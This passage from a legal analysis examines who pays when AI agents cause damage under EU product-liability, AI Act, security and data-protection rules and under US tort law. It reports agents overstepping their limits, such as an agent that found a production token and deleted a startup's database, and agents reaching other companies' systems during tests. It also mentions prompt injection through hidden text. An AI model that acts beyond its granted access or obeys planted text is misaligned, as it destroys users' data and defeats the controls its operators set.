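- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recital's example is an exploding glass bottle. Tomas would argue that deleting files outside a named folder is just as obvious.

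If a defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court also presumes the causal link. Where technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under Recital 48, which refers to machine learning, claimants do not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Defendants may rebut any of these presumptions.

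Nobody knows how generously courts will use the rule on excessive difficulties. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, called it a "loose cannon" in an interview for *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024). In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower threshold than "excessive", and doubts whether the directive allows this. The rule may not matter much for the photographs, because a log showing the instruction "Drafts" next to a deletion in another folder can be understood without knowing how the model works.

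### Defences that constant updates weaken

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11, such as that the defect probably arose only after the product went on the market. This defence is strong for a product like a toaster but usually fails for software, because it does not apply to defects that come from updates or related services within the manufacturer's control.

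Suppose the agent is safe in January, but in March the storage company changes its API so that the command "archive" erases files after a day. If the developer built the connection into the agent, it remains liable for damage in April, even though it changed nothing. If Maria connected the service on her own, the developer can still argue that its product was not defective when released and that the later fault was outside its control.

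Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A company that keeps updating its agent remains in control, so it has to keep up with research after the launch. The defence does not cover known defects that have no fix. Prompt injection is well known, so a developer would have to argue instead that the public cannot expect an agent to be immune to it. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects altogether.

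The maker of a component is not liable if the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from that product's maker. This will often be the best defence for a storage company whose service is built into an agent. The company can argue that its API correctly carried out a valid command, and that the missing folder limit was a flaw in the agent's design. The argument fails if the API itself was defective, for example if it deleted files that the command never named.

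### Who bears the loss in the end

Liability under Article 12 is joint and several, and Article 14 leaves recourse between the liable companies to national law. The directive expressly recognises one kind of recourse waiver, in which the maker of a product agrees not to seek recourse from a small company that supplied software for it. Bertuzzi suggests that large AI companies could ask their business customers for the same waiver. The directive's rule does not cover large companies, so their waivers would depend on national contract law, as would the clause in Anthropic's terms that caps liability at twelve months' fees.

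Under Article 15, neither a contract clause nor national law can cap a company's liability to the victim. A consumer who accepts an agent's terms with a $100 liability limit can still claim the full amount of a covered loss.

An outsider's contribution does not reduce the claim either. If a stranger's hidden text causes a defective agent to empty an account, the developer owes the full amount, though it may pursue the stranger. Under Article 13, however, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim, or someone for whom the victim is responsible, was also at fault for the damage. If Maria loses her own files, the developer can argue that she carelessly approved a token for the whole account. Her carelessness does not reduce Tomas's claim, because she is a third party and he is not normally responsible for his adult sister's actions.

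### Which losses count, and why PocketOS would get nothing

Only natural persons can claim, and Article 6 limits their claims to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They cannot claim for damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for work.

The directive restricts compensation for data more than compensation for property. If a defective product destroys a laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work, the owner can claim for the laptop. But recital 22 rules out compensation for any files on it that are used for professional purposes, "even if not exclusively so". The stated reason is to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

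Pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability under the directive, so there is no claim for the money if an agent orders the wrong flight or pays a fraudster. ActuIA makes this point in connection with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agent causes. Lost income can be compensated when it follows from damage the directive covers, such as an injury. National law may classify losses differently. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) describes the loss of data as a purely financial loss, but the Swedish bill still provides compensation for it.

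If the PocketOS deletion happened in the EU in 2027, with the invented $40,000 loss from the contract calculation, PocketOS would recover nothing under the directive. It is a company, the reservations were professional data, and its refunds and lost profit were purely economic losses. Even the rebuilding work might not count as a loss, because under recital 20 there may be no material loss where somebody restores the data free of charge, as Railway did. A rental firm's sole owner would qualify as a natural person but would still fail because the data was professional. A holidaymaker whose booking had vanished would have lost time and perhaps money, but no property or private data.

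Businesses therefore have to use contract or national fault-based law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to supplement the AI Act but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei. The discussion follows incidents in which agents caused harm during testing, before commercial release. The new directive also has a gap for such harm, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over bringing AI liability rules back.

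### The family photographs

Tomas is in a much better position than PocketOS because he is a private person and the scans of his parents' photographs were private data. Suppose he lost 1,500 scans, and a specialist salvages 1,200 from an old laptop's disk and rescans the other 300 from prints that a cousin kept. At €6 a picture for either service, the bill is €9,000. Recital 20 expressly includes the cost of recovering or restoring data, and Tomas can claim the full €9,000. The 1985 rules deducted €500 from claims for damaged property, but Januschewsky notes that the revised directive no longer does.

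Small changes to the facts alter the sum considerably:

- If Tomas had been selling prints of 150 of the pictures online, those files served a professional purpose. Their restoration, €900, drops out, and he can claim €8,100.
- If the storage company restores everything from a backup at no charge, he has probably lost nothing that the directive compensates.
- If there is no old laptop and no cousin with prints, there is no restoration bill either. Old family pictures have almost no market value, and the directive covers grief over them only as far as national law compensates non-material loss. Tomas could end up with a smaller claim because his loss is permanent.

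Who owes the €9,000 depends on where the defect was and on who connected the storage service.

| What went wrong | The developer built the storage service in | Maria connected it herself |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left the named folder, and the storage API was sound | Agent developer | Agent developer |
| The agent sent the right command, but the API deleted other files too | Agent developer and storage company | Storage company, if its service is a product |
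| The agent left the folder, and the API was defective because it had no undo | Agent developer and storage company | Agent developer, and the storage company if its service is a product |

In the top row, which matches the original story, the developer is liable for its own defective agent however the service was connected. In the middle row, liability depends on who connected it. If the developer built the service in, it pays for the storage company's mistake and then has to seek recourse. If Maria connected the service, Tomas can sue only the storage company under the directive, and his claim may fail if a court decides that storage is a service rather than a product.

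The bottom row depends on whether the public is entitled to expect a storage API to offer an undo. The argument that it is would be stronger for consumer storage than against Railway, whose customers are professional programmers, because Article 7 requires courts to consider the needs of the product's intended users. People who store family pictures are used to deleted files staying in a bin for some weeks. Suppose a court accepts this argument in the built-in case and assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer and 40% to the storage company. Tomas may still collect the whole €9,000 from the storage company, which can then claim €5,400 from the developer.

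### Whether the model is a defective component

The table leaves out the model provider. There is a strong case for calling a model a component. Software can be a component, and a model that runs on its provider's servers is a digital service the agent could not work without. The developer chose and connected the model, so the connection was under the developer's control. Bertuzzi gives the example of a self-driving car with a commercial AI model inside, where the model's provider would be liable along with the carmaker if the model caused a crash.

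Model providers could argue that a model produces information, which is not a product, citing the Court of Justice's *Krone* judgment on incorrect health advice in a newspaper. Bertuzzi considers the case a poor match because it was simpler and dealt with a product, not a component. It fits agents even less well, because a newspaper's reader decides whether to follow the advice, while an agent developer buys the model's output so that software can carry it out. Recital 13 excludes the content of files, but a model is the software that generates the content.

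Their better argument against finding a defect is that a general-purpose model has no single task by which to measure its safety. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor in Swansea, asked in Bertuzzi's article what safety people may expect from a program that learns by itself. A model that picks the wrong file once in a thousand times is a good component for drafting emails but a dangerous one for deleting files without confirmation. If the developer knew the error rate and still let the model delete files, the fault lies in the design of the agent, and the component maker's defence protects the provider.

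A provider might also blame changes that the developer made to the model, for example by training it further. Bertuzzi points out that the provider would have to prove the change was outside its control, which is difficult while it keeps updating the model. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform complained to him that this idea of control ignores how software develops and how much its features depend on use. Providers of openly published models can also avoid liability if they act outside any commercial activity, though a company that releases a model to win customers for its paid services would struggle to show that.

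A court will probably accept that the model is a component and spend most of its time on whether the model was defective. A claimant would have the strongest case if the model failed in a way that no sensible agent design could be expected to handle, such as by regularly ignoring explicit limits that its provider advertised it would follow. A defect will be easier to prove against the agent developer because, as Bertuzzi explains, EU law imposes far more detailed safety duties on AI applications than on models. This doesn't hurt Tomas as long as the developer can pay. If the developer is bankrupt, recovering his €9,000 may depend on proving that the model was defective.

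### Which countries are ready, and which products stay under the old rules

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Lithuania, Croatia and Hungary, whose parliament acted in December 2025. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public sign of progress.

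Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed a new Product Liability Act on 8 October and promulgated it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on a German Apple news site, reports that German consumers can also claim for lost data from 9 December. At least four states were ready in early December. Others may have followed since the summer, and the Netherlands and Slovakia were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. Austria was not ready, because the government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Its justice ministry had taken comments on a draft until 12 November. In Sweden, the responsible parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but the bill would not take effect until 1 January 2027.

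The Commission can take action against states that miss the deadline. In September, it sent governments letters of formal notice over other directives, giving them two months to respond, as The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reported. This does little to help a victim in the meantime. Under general EU law, a directive binds states, not private companies, so if Tomas were in Austria, he could not rely on it directly against the agent's developer. The court would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and he might have a claim against the state for the delay.

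Even in Germany or Hungary, the old rules still govern every product placed on the market or put into service before 9 December 2026. Article 2 originally applied the new rules only to products launched after 9 December, which left products launched on that day under neither regime. In May 2026 the European Union corrected the date to "after 8 December".

The launch date of a cloud agent is not always clear. Placing a product on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, so an agent that went on sale in 2025 appears to fall under the old law, even for a customer who subscribes in 2027. But under recital 40, a substantial modification through an update or an AI system's continuous learning counts as a new launch on the day it happens. Fixing a typo in a menu would not qualify, but adding the power to delete files probably would if the developer had not foreseen it in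 the original risk assessment. Replacing the underlying model, which developers do every few months, falls somewhere in between. If Maria's agent dates from 2025 and has not changed substantially since, Tomas has to argue under the old law that software is a product at all, and that law does not list destroyed data as a separate category of damage.

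## The EU AI Act's value-chain duties and EU security rules

Businesses that lose data to an agent can't use the Product Liability Directive, so outside contract they depend on national fault law. The claimant has to show that the defendant fell below some standard of care, and EU regulation is an obvious source for that standard.

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that make or use AI, but it gives victims no right to damages. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products. The authority may fine the company, but none of the fine goes to the victim. Which authority supervises an agent depends partly on who made its model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 law amending the Act, puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of most supervision of agents whose developer belongs to the same corporate group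 as the model provider. National authorities generally supervise agents that run on a model from outside the developer's group.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act's main value-chain rules apply only to *high-risk* systems. Most of these are on a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and marking exams. Tidying Maria's folder and the coding job PocketOS gave its agent are not on the list.

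A general assistant may still qualify as high-risk because of how its developer advertises it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly useful, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intended for those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so a developer could not avoid the classification by splitting the screening of applicants among several sub-agents.

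The guidelines would not bind courts, but this reading would bring many consumer agents under the high-risk rules. If Maria's agent came with the slogan "give it any job", its developer would need risk management, logging and human oversight for the whole product, even though she only uses it to tidy files.

The Act's list of high-risk systems also includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. An agent that helps to run a large cloud host might qualify, but the omnibus excludes systems used solely for assistance, efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

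### When a customer becomes the provider

Suppose a hotel chain in Munich buys an assistant that its developer sells only for filing documents. The hotel sets it to reject unsuitable job applications, which it keeps with a storage company. The hotel is no longer just a deployer. Under Article 25, which the Commission reproduces in its amended form on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a business becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

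- It puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. The hotel has done this.

The agent developer is then no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the hotel comply. The omnibus made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the developer has to supply technical documentation, tell the hotel about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing.

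This could be valuable, because a hotel that learns the assistant sometimes continues into the next folder can add a limit before it loses anything. But once the hotel has received a list of failure modes, it can hardly argue in court that a failure on the list was unforeseeable.

The duty does not apply, however, if the developer has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that consistently rules out high-risk uses therefore owes the hotel no cooperation. Under the draft guidelines, a developer that advertises its agent for everything is probably a high-risk provider already, so the duty matters mainly for developers that advertise a limited purpose and don't mention others.

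### The written agreement with tool suppliers

Article 25(4) comes closest to regulating the tool operator. It applies to the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, an AI model, or "tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in that system. The two must make a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

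The listed words cover a storage service, a payment interface or a search engine. Suppliers that offer tools or services to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, except when they supply general-purpose AI models. A hobbyist who publishes a connector between the hotel's agent and its storage under such a licence needs no agreement. The storage company is not exempt, even if it charges nothing, because a free account is not an open-source licence.

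It is harder to tell whether a service that an agent merely calls is "used or integrated" in the agent. One argument for covering such services is that "used" would otherwise add little to "integrated". The Act's explanatory recital supports the opposite reading, because it refers to items "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". The purposes it lists, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, are also mostly stages of building a system, such as training and testing a model.

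Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, treats this as an open question. An agent may connect to a web service only while it is running, so the service's operator may not know that a high-risk system is calling it, and the system's provider may be unable to get the operator to sign an agreement. But the service's output can directly affect the agent's behaviour and risks. Schnurr proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers further up the chain would pass information down through their own contracts.

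Three versions of the storage connection show how much depends on this choice:

| How the agent reaches the storage service | If "used" includes every call | If the provider must have incorporated the service | Under Schnurr's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider built the connection and has a contract with the storage company for it | Agreement required | Agreement required | Agreement required |
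| The hotel, now the provider, connects its ordinary storage account | Agreement required | Probably required | Not required, unless the contract concerns the screening system |
| The agent finds a token in a file and calls the API, as at PocketOS | Agreement required in theory, but nobody planned the call | Not required | Not required |

Schnurr would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they advertised their service for such uses or knowingly accepted them. If the Commission adopted this, most large tool operators would presumably add the exclusion, and the duty would rarely apply to them. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which run services that agents call. The practical problem is still real, because a company cannot sign an agreement with a customer it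 doesn't know it has.

Where Article 25(4) applies, the hotel could ask the storage company which commands are irreversible, request notice before the API changes, and arrange access to records of what its agent did. Schnurr would allow broader requests the more a service influences the system's risks. But the article does not oblige the storage company to check the agent's commands, so a company that answered every question and then executed a mistaken deletion would still have complied.

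Enforcement against tool operators is doubtful too. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that parliamentary officials agreed during the omnibus negotiations to extend the cooperation duties to model providers and attach sanctions to breaches. Under the final law, breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. But the new clause refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", and an ordinary storage company is neither, as the Act uses those words. On that wording, an authority could fine the hotel for a missing agreement but perhaps not the storage company that refused to sign it.

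### What deployers and model providers must do

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. The hotel has a provider's duties because it repurposed the system, and these duties as well because it uses it. In practice, somebody at the hotel needs the power to stop the agent and enough knowledge to notice when it leaves the applicants' folder. PocketOS would have had none of these duties, because its coding agent was not high-risk.

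Model providers have duties whether or not anyone uses their model in a high-risk system. Article 53 requires them to give companies that intend to build on a general-purpose model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. Anthropic must therefore give this documentation to an agent developer such as Cursor, but it has no such duty to the rental firms or to Railway, which neither builds on the model nor chooses it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

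Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm to things such as public health, security or fundamental rights. An ordinary customer's lost database would not qualify, but a tendency to ignore limits might if it appeared in millions of agents.

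The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines who inside a model provider should manage these risks. The voluntary code, which companies can use to show compliance, separates four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Records of how a provider assigned these responsibilities could help a claimant prove negligence, because they would show who knew of a risk and who had the job of reducing it.

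The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff. The EU maintains that its rules are sufficient for increasingly capable models. But legal experts questioned the scope of the Commission's powers after agents reached other companies' systems during tests, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may clarify this.

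The Act applies to providers that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Operating a tool does not by itself bring a company under the Act. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) analyses the Act's duties for four key actors: providers of foundation models, companies that fine-tune them, companies that integrate them into products, and deployers.

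### When the high-risk duties begin

Articles 25 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

A high-risk system that is already on the market on the relevant date stays exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. If a developer launches a recruitment agent in November 2027, later customers can buy the same version without triggering the duties. The exemption may not last long for agents, because developers often replace the model or add tools, and some of those changes will be significant.

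MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that the Commission promised guidelines on the value chain for 2026. According to the Commission's May draft on high-risk systems, separate guidelines on Article 25 were in preparation. The omnibus also gave the Commission the task of explaining Article 26. Guidance on whether a called API is "used or integrated" would be particularly useful. The AI Office may publish model contract terms for Article 25(4), but companies would not have to use them.

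### Security rules that already cover some tool operators

EU security law does not depend on whether an agent is high-risk, and much of it applies directly to the companies that receive an agent's commands.

| Law | Tool operators it covers | What they must control | Applies from | Can a victim claim under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices, including the remote services their products need | Unauthorised access to data and functions, and changes to data that the user has not authorised | 11 December 2027; reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | No |
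| NIS2 directive | Cloud hosts, online marketplaces and others, usually from 50 employees | Access to their systems, authentication, backups and recovery | 18 October 2024, through national laws, some of them late | No |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Any company that processes personal data for itself or for a customer | Accidental or unlawful loss, destruction, alteration and access | 25 May 2018 | Yes, under Article 82 |

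#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products rather than cloud services as such. It generally does not cover a storage company that operates only through a website. If the company also offers a desktop app, the Act covers the app and the company's own remote systems that the app needs to function. Railway distributes a command-line program that depends on its servers, so the Act could apply to Railway in the same way. It would not necessarily cover a separate interface that only outside agents use.

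One requirement close to the problem in Maria's case is that the manufacturer must protect stored data against any modification "not authorised by the user", where the product's risk assessment makes this relevant. Maria had authorised deletions only in Drafts. A claimant could argue that software which accepts her token without enforcing that limit does not meet the requirement.

The argument is stronger against the agent developer, if its agent is a product under the Act, because the developer's software receives both Maria's instruction and the proposed command. The storage company would answer that Maria authorised the deletion when she approved a token that allowed it. The text does not make clear whether the permission that counts is the one the service can see or the one that exists only in the user's conversation with an agent.

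Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for breaching the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements. For high-risk AI, the omnibus confirms that a product meeting that act's security requirements also meets those of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

#### NIS2 and its implementing rules

NIS2 deals with the security of organisations. Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets out its detailed requirements for cloud hosts, online marketplaces and several other digital businesses. These companies must have an access policy that covers other computer systems as well as people, and must assign access rights according to *least privilege*, giving each user or program only the access its task requires.

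A token that can delete a production database seems a poor fit with that principle if its owner only needs it to manage web domains. But the rules concern access to the company's own network and information systems. Railway could argue that it protects its internal systems properly and that customers decide what programs may do in their own projects. That defence would be weaker if Railway offered no narrower token, because customers would then lack the means to apply least privilege themselves.

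The implementing rules also require backups to be kept in a safe place outside the original system's network, with controlled access. These requirements seem intended to protect the host's own continuity, and they don't clearly give each customer a right to have changes undone. The most important companies can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for a breach, but NIS2 doesn't give customers a claim.

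#### The GDPR

The GDPR is the exception, because Article 82 gives people a direct claim for material and non-material damage. This claim covers some losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

Suppose PocketOS had served German car-rental firms, and a customer whose booking disappeared had to pay €180 more for another car. She has no claim under the Product Liability Directive because she lost only money. But her booking is personal data, which Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to protect against accidental destruction and be able to restore promptly. If inadequate security caused her extra cost, she could claim the €180 from the rental firm, which decided why to process the data. She could also claim from PocketOS or Railway if the company had breached its own security duties. Liability would be joint and several, so each liable company would owe her the full amount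 until she was paid.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has made such claims easier to prove. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about hacked tax records, it held that the company must prove its security measures were appropriate, although a breach alone does not prove they were inadequate. Railway would therefore have to justify offering an undo in its dashboard but not in its API. In *juris* (2024), the court held that a company cannot escape liability merely by blaming an employee who ignored instructions, so a deployer is unlikely to escape it merely by blaming its agent.

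The GDPR may also help Tomas, because photographs in which he is recognisable are his personal data, though a picture of an empty beach is not. The GDPR does not apply to Maria's purely private activities, but it does apply to the companies that supply her with the agent and the storage. If the scans are permanently lost, he could claim for distress, for which compensation under the Product Liability Directive is uncertain. He would have to prove actual damage and might not receive much. In a 2024 case about scraped Facebook data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested around €100 for the mere loss of control over personal data.

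Article 82 of the GDPR gives PocketOS and the rental firms little help in recovering their losses. The GDPR protects information about people, and a company's lost profit is not a loss to the person whose booking disappeared.

### How a breach can lead to damages in Germany

The other EU rules can still matter in a damages claim through national law. Germany's civil code offers two main routes. Section 823(1) covers careless damage to certain protected interests, such as health and property, but not pure economic loss. Section 823(2) makes a person liable for culpably breaking a law meant to protect others, known as a *protective statute*. This second route can cover pure economic loss, so it is more promising for a business.

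Suppose a rental firm in Cologne loses €1,500 because of a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Under section 823(1), it has to identify damaged property. German courts have treated erasing data as damage to the disk that held it, but here the disk belongs to the cloud host or its supplier. The firm could argue that the law should protect its data as a separate right, but that would be a risky basis for a €1,500 lawsuit.

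Under section 823(2), the firm would have to prove that the defendant broke a rule meant to protect people in the firm's position against this kind of loss, that the breach was at least negligent, and that it caused the €1,500 loss. An EU rule can qualify even if it has no damages clause. After the diesel emissions scandal, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that EU vehicle-approval rules protect individual buyers as well as the public. The Federal Court of Justice then used section 823(2) to award buyers between 5% and 15% of the purchase price, even where the carmaker was only negligent.

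The Cologne firm would find it difficult to repeat this success:

- Articles 25 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply to an ordinary coding agent. Even for a high-risk system, Article 25(4) mainly helps the provider comply, and a missing agreement would rarely be what caused a deletion.
- A court could read NIS2 as protecting the reliability of important services in general, rather than each customer's profits.
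- The Cyber Resilience Act mentions changes that the user has not authorised, which sounds more like individual protection. Its main requirements do not apply until December 2027, however, and may not cover the host's API.

A job applicant might have a stronger claim against the Munich hotel. If nobody supervised the agent and it wrongly deleted her application, she could argue that the duty of human oversight exists to protect people like her. She would still have to show what she lost, which is hard if she might not have got the job anyway.

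Private claimants have an easier path through the presumptions in the Product Liability Directive.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant established a defendant's fault, courts would also, in certain cases, have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did or failed to do. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

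This left evidence and causation in business claims to 27 national legal systems. German courts can order a party to produce particular documents, but a party has no general right to search its opponent's files. The Cologne firm would need Cursor's settings and logs, PocketOS's records and Railway's account of its tokens, all of which belong to other companies.

The proposal would not have resolved this case. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems. The presumption could have applied to other systems where causation was excessively difficult to prove, but nobody disputes that the agent's command caused the deletion. The dispute is about which company was careless, and the proposal set no new standard of care for agent developers or tool operators.

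Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, criticised the proposal for similar reasons while it was still pending. They thought its reliance on fault was inadequate for autonomous and unpredictable systems, and that it gave too little help with evidence. They argued that AI's inherent risks could justify harmonised strict liability across the EU. Liability would compensate victims and encourage companies to take more care, including against harms missed by the risk assessments the AI Act requires.

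Agents strengthen part of this argument. Reed and colleagues explain that a risk can arise from how several companies' technologies interact and appear only when someone uses them together. Each company can then plausibly claim to have acted reasonably, while the victim bears the whole loss. A strict liability rule would avoid that outcome, and it could cover businesses and purely financial losses.

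Lawmakers also have good reasons to be cautious about strict liability. The revised Product Liability Directive is only beginning to apply, so nobody knows yet how many victims it will leave uncompensated. If strict liability covered every financial loss, one small error could lead to enormous claims. For example, if an agent deleted a database that a thousand shops depend on, the claims could far exceed what its developer could insure. Lawmakers would also have to choose whom to make strictly liable. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible to regulators, but also take account of each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Those criteria are sensible for dividing a loss, but applying them means investigating each company's conduct, which strict liability is supposed to spare the victim.

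A narrower law is easier to justify at present. It could give business claimants access to the relevant logs and make each company explain why it chose its token scopes, confirmation steps and backups, while still requiring fault for liability. This would help the Cologne firm find out what happened without making anyone liable for every mistake an agent makes. The firm might still lose, since the records could show that every company had followed normal industry practice.

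## US negligence and product liability law

American victims who have no contract with the companies behind an agent rely mainly on tort law, which judges in each state have developed from older cases about cars, contractors and machinery. The examples here use California law because Anthropic, Anysphere and Railway all have offices in San Francisco and California's Supreme Court has ruled repeatedly on purely financial losses. A court could apply another state's law and would sometimes reach a different result.

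PocketOS, with its hypothetical loss of $40,000, and the rental firms, with $1,500 each, are possible claimants, but neither claim involves a physical injury. For comparison, suppose a rental firm in Sacramento had marked a car in PocketOS's software as off the road because of worn brakes. The mark was lost with the database, and on Saturday a clerk working from the three-month-old copy rented the car to a customer, Elena. The brakes failed and she broke her leg.

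### Whether PocketOS was careless

People and companies in California must generally take reasonable care not to physically injure others, so Elena can sue PocketOS for negligence even if she has never heard of it. She would argue that PocketOS was careless in deciding what the agent could access and in supervising it.

Her argument about access is the easier one. PocketOS left a token that could alter live systems in a file its agent could read. American judges sometimes assess such an omission with Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*. Suppose moving the token would have taken $100 of a programmer's time, and leaving it there created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200,000 loss. *P* × *L* is then $200, so leaving the token would be negligent under the formula.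 With the same burden and loss, it would not be negligent if the chance were one in two thousand or lower.

PocketOS would reply that it didn't know the token could delete anything. That would reduce the risk it should have foreseen, but PocketOS knew the token could change live web domains, which was reason enough to keep the token away from an agent.

Accounts differ on how the agent got its access. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure and had given it production-level access. Crane says the agent was working in staging and found the production token itself. Elena could win on either version, but a jury would probably blame PocketOS more if it gave the agent production access than if it left a token where the agent could find it.

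Supervision is harder to judge, because nobody can step in during a nine-second deletion. A deployer has to supervise an agent mainly through the settings it chooses beforehand, such as which commands need a person's approval. The written rules that PocketOS gave its agent would help both sides, because they show that PocketOS took some care, but also that it foresaw destructive commands and relied on written instructions that a model could fail to follow.

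If PocketOS had taken every sensible precaution and the agent had still caused the accident, Elena's negligence claim against it would fail. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* suggests that negligence may be an inadequate framework for AI agents generally if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. The PocketOS deletion is a poor example of this problem because several easy precautions were missing.

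### Why the agent does not count as an employee

An employer is generally liable for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If a human programmer at PocketOS had found the token, guessed that the volume belonged to staging and deleted it, Elena could hold PocketOS liable for the programmer's carelessness without proving that the company itself did anything wrong.

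The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law, instead describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. In legal terms, the coding agent is more like a company's forklift than the employee driving it. Elena therefore has to show that a company was at fault, unless she can use product liability.

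In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes extending employer liability to some software. The law would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. Without such a rule, he argues, businesses could escape liability by replacing workers with software.

This would help Elena, but the control test is hard to apply to agents. PocketOS gave the agent its task and could stop using it, while Cursor and Anthropic determined most of its behaviour and could change it with an update. A court would also need a standard for deciding whether the agent acted negligently. It could ask what a competent programmer would have done with a strange token, but some of the work agents do may have no human equivalent.

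Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs only targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. On that view, Elena should also consider whether the companies that made the agent are liable.

### Whether a coding agent is a product

Elena can sue Cursor for negligence, but she would have to prove that it was careless. Strict product liability would not require that proof. However, it applies only to products, and American courts have usually treated stand-alone code and digital platforms as services (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*).

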